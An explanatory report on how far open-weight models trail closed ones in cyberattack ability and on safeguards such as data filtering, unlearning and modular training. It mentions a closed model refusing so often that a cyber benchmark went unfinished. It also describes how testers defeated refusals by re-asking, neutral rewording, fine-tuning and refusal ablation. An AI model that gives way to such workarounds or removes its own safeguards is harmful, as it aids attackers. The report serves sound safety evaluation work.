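The other test was the 32-step attack, called The Last Ones. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

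AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts would help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

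DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers. The model occasionally refused a narrow task, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI cautions that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks and cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also notes that the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Finally, it warns that a lag measured against models from February cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

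CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) separately found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities but was still well behind the April models. On ExploitBench, which scores a model on how powerful an attack it can build from a known flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

### Kimi K3 and the missing refusals

Two weeks later the two institutes published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had just become available as a service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21, which suggests that a difference of a few points means little. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average they also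 ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious result, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. They called these results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

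Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses.

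SaferAI's tests showed the same contrast. As The Next Web reports, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 did refuse most of the 30 openly malicious questions CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend on the wording of the request, which an attacker can choose.

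### Why the estimates differ

By December there were several newer estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for the research group Epoch AI in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Raschka's estimate from December covers general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's own series for general ability and a test of visual reasoning based on furniture assembly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, took its general figure from other groups' data.

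| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models up to October 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

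Part of the variation is real, because a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it equally good at new problems. CAISI saw signs of this in GLM-5.2, which did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have been in its training data.

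Easy tests hide the gap. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent, although Mythos Preview was far better at building attacks. To avoid this problem, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares each generation of models on the benchmarks of its own time.

Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ only in the end date he uses. When its weights were released on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared over the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The lag at release is the better guide to how long defenders have, because attackers got the capability then. This lag also varies a lot between models. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

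Raschka's method counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders have longer than 64 days to prepare only if they get early access to such a private model. The cyber estimates are more useful than Raschka's for planning against cyberattacks, and it makes sense to plan for the short end of their range, since attackers need only one good open-weight model.

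### Checking the estimate against Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview offers a way to test these numbers. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, the range would be October 2026 to February 2027.

The first candidate was GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in this conclusion. Abdullahi (2026) described the result more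 cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Barry's estimate of a six to seven month lag also suggests that GLM-5.3 fell slightly short, because it would put the model level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, is a clearer case. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Epoch AI considered it a modest improvement over its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on cyber benchmarks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the tests, which used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model got through the hardest network.

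So an open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos Preview by 4 November at the latest, about seven months after April and just inside the predicted period. Measured from Mythos 5, the lag was about five months. The match is approximate, because a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, and it does not cover every skill. Moonshot AI says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, so the model may do worse at that than at attacks through a network. AISI's estimate held for the April jump, although AISI had warned in July that it might not.

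In early December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the network that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to breach. By the same calculation, open models would do so four to seven months after that report, between April and July 2027, or somewhat earlier if the count starts from the models' release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

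### What shortens the buffer and what lengthens it

Distillation is one of the main suspected causes when an open-weight model catches up quickly. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering good answers from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3.

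The Decoder suggests that distillation would also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on cyber ones. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied answers would contain few examples of such work. This fits the July results, but so would other explanations, such as Moonshot AI choosing to spend less of its training on hacking. If blocked answers were the obstacle, Moonshot AI had overcome it three months later, when K3.1 Pro, made by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, matched Mythos 5. Some of the missing ability may have been the persistence to finish a long task, which a developer can train without any examples of hacking.

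Falling costs shorten the time defenders have before people with little money can use a new capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. People who can't rent a large machine therefore have to wait for one of these smaller models, even after the first open-weight equivalent appears. But renting is getting cheaper too, and with an attack already costing only 42 dollars, this extra wait matters much less.

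Models can also improve after release through scaffolds, programs around a model that let it use tools and divide up its work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent. A lag measured on release day doesn't include these gains, which are a mild version of the sudden improvement that worries Toner.

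China's shortage of chips gives defenders more time, since most of the leading open-weight models come from there. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. It is hard to say how much time this adds. Despite the shortage, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of the public frontier in general ability, though Kratsios alleged that the company had used Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. Toner thinks chip controls can limit who trains frontier models but can't stop someone from running an existing model on eight chips in a basement.

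Developers can give defenders more time by holding models back. When a closed developer restricts access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, competitors also have fewer chances to distil it. Open-weight developers can wait before they publish weights, but so far their waits have been short. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after offering the model as a service, and it waited no longer than that with K3.1 Pro.

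## Which safeguards survive when users can change the model?

Once a model's weights are public, its developer has to rely on safeguards inside the model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous questions it could answer, or ensure that it lacks the knowledge to answer them. Tampering can defeat both safeguards, but refusals take less effort to undo because the knowledge is still in the weights and the user only has to change how the model responds. If the knowledge is missing, the user has to collect the material and teach it to the model.

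*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says safety fine-tuning is often only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b fit this description. Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it maintained its performance on general benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science.

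### Safeguards added after training

Researchers have tried for years to make safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive it. Unlearning is more ambitious, and aims to remove the unwanted knowledge from a finished model. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. RMU pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted subject, so that the later layers get little usable information. It tries to leave the numbers for other text unchanged. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the numbers for harmful text away from their original pattern.

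These methods have mostly been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When others test these defences, the best last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many for only dozens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples.) Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

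Each group had also chosen the attacks it tested its defence against. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a compliant, specific and convincing answer. For each model and attack, the testers searched for the settings that did the most damage, but counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. This excluded models that agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to help anyone.

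All 21 models failed. The worst score for each was above 0.74, whatever its family, size or added defences. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reached 0.88. The best of its defended versions scored 0.12 lower, but the defence had already reduced the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and attacks overcame all of them. Two of the defences also reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to below 0.10. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack. After tuning, one cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was ineffective against the full-strength attack, and a real attacker has no reason to choose the weak one. Early tests on two larger models gave no sign that size helps. A Llama model with 70 billion weights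 reached a harm score of 0.93, while the smaller version reached 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the same tests, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the models' refusals, so a business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may remove part of a safeguard without noticing.

### Keeping the knowledge out

TamperBench covered safeguards based on refusal. The leading alternative is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI and AISI, is the most thorough public test. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using the same design but different data. They targeted biology that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for real weapons information.

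The full filter has four steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and draws up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91 per cent of the total, go straight into the training set.
3. A classifier, a small model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Its training examples include ordinary biology, so that it can learn the difference.
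4. The developer discards the documents that score above a threshold and trains the model on what remains.

The word search is crude but takes almost no computation, and it leaves less than a tenth of the text for the classifier to check. Running the classifier therefore took only an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

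O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak filter. In the main stage of training, both discarded every document that contained two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents. In a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36 per cent, while the weak filter used the classifier to keep harmless documents and removed 4.96 per cent. Both filters therefore removed a good deal of harmless biology. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that such large cuts may have effects that standard tests miss.

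The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure with the public multiple-choice test for this subject, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a format in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

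The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking.

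O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than withhold knowledge, by training the filtered models on false biology written by another model. This added no clear protection and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the tests.

### What it costs to undo a filter

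Computers carry out the ten thousand steps, and the four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates from that figure that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than 100 dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to get the data. The documents and test questions for their harmless stand-in cost another team over 200,000 dollars to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, though they did not test this. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a serious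 obstacle. The need for data would probably stop a novice working alone but would hardly slow a state. Only one group has to pay for it, since that group can share the retrained model with everyone else.

Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when the filtered-out data is easy to get. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. Evo 2's developers, for instance, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the training data.

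The filter was more effective in larger models and barely changed their performance on other proteins. But its effect varied between viruses. In the largest model, most of the loss in predicting mutations was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance for $47 to $79 of chip time. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so nobody would have to hire experts to write them.

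### The open-book problem

A model trained on data filtered to remove a subject can still use information about that subject when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question both alone (closed-book) and with the abstract that contained the answer (open-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

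The main gap in data filtering is that models can still use information they are given, which matters more now that they routinely search the web and read long documents. Circuit breaking partly filled this gap, since models with both safeguards tended to fail the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. But when the testers supplied the answer and also fine-tuned the models, no combination of safeguards worked.

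It is less certain how much a model trained on filtered data can help with hazardous papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could usually find it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search the literature of their field better than beginners, so a model without knowledge of the field may also be a poor researcher. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models. Filtering should be more likely to make a difference in a long project, where the model has to judge which of fifty papers is relevant and notice that two of them conflict, than when an abstract contains the answer.

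### Finer filters

Filtering whole documents is wasteful. If an article about water-saving greenhouses contains one sentence on food poisoning, the developer has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual words instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous ability.

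The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token to decide whether the token is medical, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In the more effective version, a blank marker replaces each medical token and the model learns nothing from that position. The rest of the document stays in the training data.

The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. They did slightly worse in biology, and Rathi and Radford detected no loss in other subjects.

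Rathi and Radford also tested a common objection to keeping models ignorant of dangerous subjects, which is that a model has to understand a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with the blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

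The factor of 7,000 describes the model before anyone tampers with it, so it is weak evidence of how long the model would stay ignorant afterward. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this directly, again with medicine, by counting how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They also tested their own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them.

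| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model, as measured by Glarou and Jaggi.*

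At the largest size, token filtering lasted about twice as long as document filtering, and suppression about twenty times as long. Suppression's lead also grew with each increase in model size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of seventeen novels, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. The advantage also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the two largest models on medical questions, the suppressed models ended up level with the token-filtered ones.

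These figures are much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, but the two tests are hard to compare. Predicting the next word of a medical article depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly. Answering specialised questions requires facts, and it may take a lot of training text to cover the right ones.

### The weaker result from gpt-oss

OpenAI used filters from GPT-4o to screen the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biological knowledge, and roughly halved the text from several other biological datasets. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it did not. gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability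 would predict.

This is the only one of these experiments on a model that was near the frontier when it appeared, so it deserves weight. But it did not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two models differed in other ways. The comparison mainly shows that a model can learn biology well from half as much text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their subject. The tests differed too, since OpenAI's biology tests included troubleshooting experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which rely on reasoning as well as facts. Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that if extra biology text makes so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back.

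### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a developer who wanted to give virologists a fuller version would have to train a second model, which is very expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The research company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic.

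GRAM collects each kind of hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons that does much of the processing. GRAM adds several small blocks beside it, one for each hazardous subject, and the layer's output is the sum of the blocks that are switched on:

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + … + m₄ × module₄(input)

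Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During training, the type of text determines which weights can change. When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual. The developer occasionally switches on a module at random during this training so that the core learns to work with or without one. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both the core and the virology module. The resulting update always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time, about half in the main experiment, so knowledge of virology builds up in the module. To publish a version without the module, the developer deletes it from the file, and users who download that file can't switch it back on.

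Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that one training run gives 16 versions of the model, because each of four subjects can be on or off. Roland and colleagues tested only six: the version with no modules, the four with a single module, and the one with all four. Virology worked as well with all four modules as it did alone.

The main test of GRAM used models with 800 million weights and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with little loss in other areas. Producing the five versions compared took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM.

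GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data and measured how well the models could still predict text on the removed subjects. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training, while the GRAM models did only as well as one that had completed 60 per cent. Unlabelled virology text that gets past a filter trains the whole model, whereas in GRAM the virology module seems to absorb much of it, because that module is already the part best suited to the subject.

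Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The trend at the two largest sizes also rests on only one training run for each.

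The test of tampering was mild. The attacker had about half a million tokens at every model size, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the apparent gain in resistance may therefore come from the attack being smaller relative to larger models. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

AE Studio draws a bolder conclusion in its newsletter, which promotes a Wall Street Journal article by the company's founder, Judd Rosenblatt. He wants an American developer to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. AE Studio has an obvious interest in the method, and no experiment so far supports such a large claim. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never.

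### Can dangerous skills be separated from useful ones?

All these methods assume that someone can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues think this is possible for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. They doubt that it works for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without learning any special facts, and when other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

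Biology is the more promising case for filtering. Much of what concerns experts lies in specialised papers about particular pathogens and techniques, and a general-purpose assistant can do most of its work without them. It is still hard to decide how much to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche topic. But removing a whole field also removes more useful biology, and if only a niche topic is removed, the model may be able to work out the missing facts from related ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, lists this ability to combine harmless pieces among the unsolved problems.

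Cyberattack skills are much harder to separate from ordinary programming skills. Finding a weakness in a program means working out what the code will do with input its author did not expect, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. Moving through a network takes knowledge of operating systems and the ability to finish long tasks. A developer could filter descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but a model with web access can look them up, as the DeepSeek agent in the Zhuhai case did. Filtering out everything that contributes to cyberattack skills would also remove programming ability, one of the main reasons people use these models.

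GRAM's cybersecurity results don't show whether a model can still break into computer systems after its cybersecurity module is deleted. That module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, and found that deleting the module made it worse at predicting security papers.

Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model still did very well on AISI's simulated networks, which suggests that a narrow reduction may not be enough. Keeping models ignorant therefore looks like a weak safeguard against cyberattack at present, and defenders should plan as if published models will have whatever hacking skill their general ability allows.

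### Untested at the frontier

Even in biology, the positive results come from small models. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest of these, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for their size and had not gone through post-training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules and its core.

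The evidence on how model size affects filtering is mixed. Filters clearly leave a larger gap in larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to close the gap, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Rathi and Radford also worry that the trend could reverse at some size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In their experiments with deliberately bad labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective, although a stricter threshold partly offset this.

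Developers of large models could supply the missing evidence, since several of them already filter their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these developers had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Some filters have other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material from the training text, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future models.

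## How can a developer test what its weights would allow?

A developer that can't count on its safeguards lasting has to find out, before it publishes a model, what people could do with it once the safeguards are gone. Ordinary safety testing doesn't measure this. Evaluators send the finished model a set of requests and record how often it refuses and how good its answers are. The results are close to what customers will get if the model is closed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, they give only a lower bound on what people could do with an open-weight model, because anyone can change it after downloading it.

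OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much testing a model as released can understate what its weights would allow. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave it extra training in biology, it scored above the estimated level of human experts.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only against jailbreaks. It warned that people who run the model on their own machines can get around the safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

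In a worst-case test, evaluators fine-tune the model or edit its weights, as an attacker might, then measure the most dangerous performance they can get from it. This too gives only a lower bound, since a more skilful attacker might get more, but it is a much tighter one. The method can also be useful for closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of jailbreaks the evaluators had held back, so tampering with a model can help predict its weaknesses to new prompts.

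### The safety gap

How far apart are the two kinds of test? Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The ideal measurement would use realistic, dangerous questions with answers written by experts. They knew of no such collection, and publishing one would itself be risky, so they used an estimate:

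effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of almost 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. The questions are mostly harmless but require knowledge that would also help someone do harm. The software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote 1,111 such requests for this purpose, with another model's help.

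They removed the safeguards in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern.

The main experiment used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent. An increase in compliance from 5 to 95 per cent would raise the largest model's score from 0.04 to 0.81, but the smallest model's only from 0.03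 to 0.52, because the largest model is more accurate in biology.

Dombrowski and colleagues consider tests of the shipped version misleading because the original models' scores stayed roughly level as size increased. A developer that tested only those models would have concluded that a 405-billion-weight model was about as safe to publish as a 1-billion-weight one.

The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two families with ordinary refusal training are not enough to establish a general rule. The numbers are also rough, partly because multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. The biology questions also come from the public test that O'Brien and colleagues found partly guessable. The smallest model scored 55 per cent, only nine points more than always picking the longest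 answer would.

The choice of attack also matters. Fine-tuning typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the larger models declined less. Refusal ablation did almost no damage. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might therefore conclude that an attacker has to accept a worse model, when refusal ablation is cheaper and avoids most of the loss.

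### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it already knows, but an attacker with money can also teach it more. For the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised training data, and had a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They simulated the attack using OpenAI's best internal methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

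OpenAI called the approach malicious fine-tuning and applied it to biology and cybersecurity. The company left out a third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the level that would raise concern and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

#### Biology

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained it to search the web while it worked, because OpenAI had found that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests. The training data included public question sets and OpenAI's own collections. In early trials, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

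They compared the result with o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on making a biological threat | About 20% | Below o3, no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
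| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
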